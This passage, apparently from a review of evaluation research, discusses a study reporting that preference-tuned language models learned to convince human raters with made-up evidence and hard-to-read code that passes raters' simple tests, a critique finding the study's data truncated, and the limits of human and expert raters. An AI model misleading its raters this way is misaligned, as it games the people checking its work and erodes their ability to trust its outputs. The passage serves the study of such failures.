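After tuning, raters' approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 points, although the models were correct hardly more often. The tuned question-answering model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters tried. Raters spent at least as long on the tuned models' outputs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

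Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that Wen and colleagues' training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models also never saw the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues corrected the setup for the general reward model, used a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

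They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of its prompts had also been cut short. Their result makes it doubtful that ordinary preference tuning misleads people this much. Even so, raters who read the original models' outputs accepted far more wrong answers after tuning than before. A team that relies on human approval should therefore include some questions with known answers at every checkpoint, to see whether its raters' error rates are changing.

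Some tasks are too hard for the available raters even before the model is tuned. Wen and colleagues' programming raters were students experienced in Python who could run the code, yet they misjudged 31% of the untuned model's programs. The passage raters chose wrongly between two options more than 40% of the time, not much better than guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes. The correct answers came from people with no time limit, so more time would help on such tasks, but each label would cost much more.

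Raters can be hard to find for specialist work. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that business executives face, describes expert judgement as the best way to assess open-ended tasks. It also warns that another group of experts would give different numbers, and that the original experts may not be available to rate the next model. Without them, a team can't measure an automated judge's error rates on the new model's answers, and the old correction may no longer apply.
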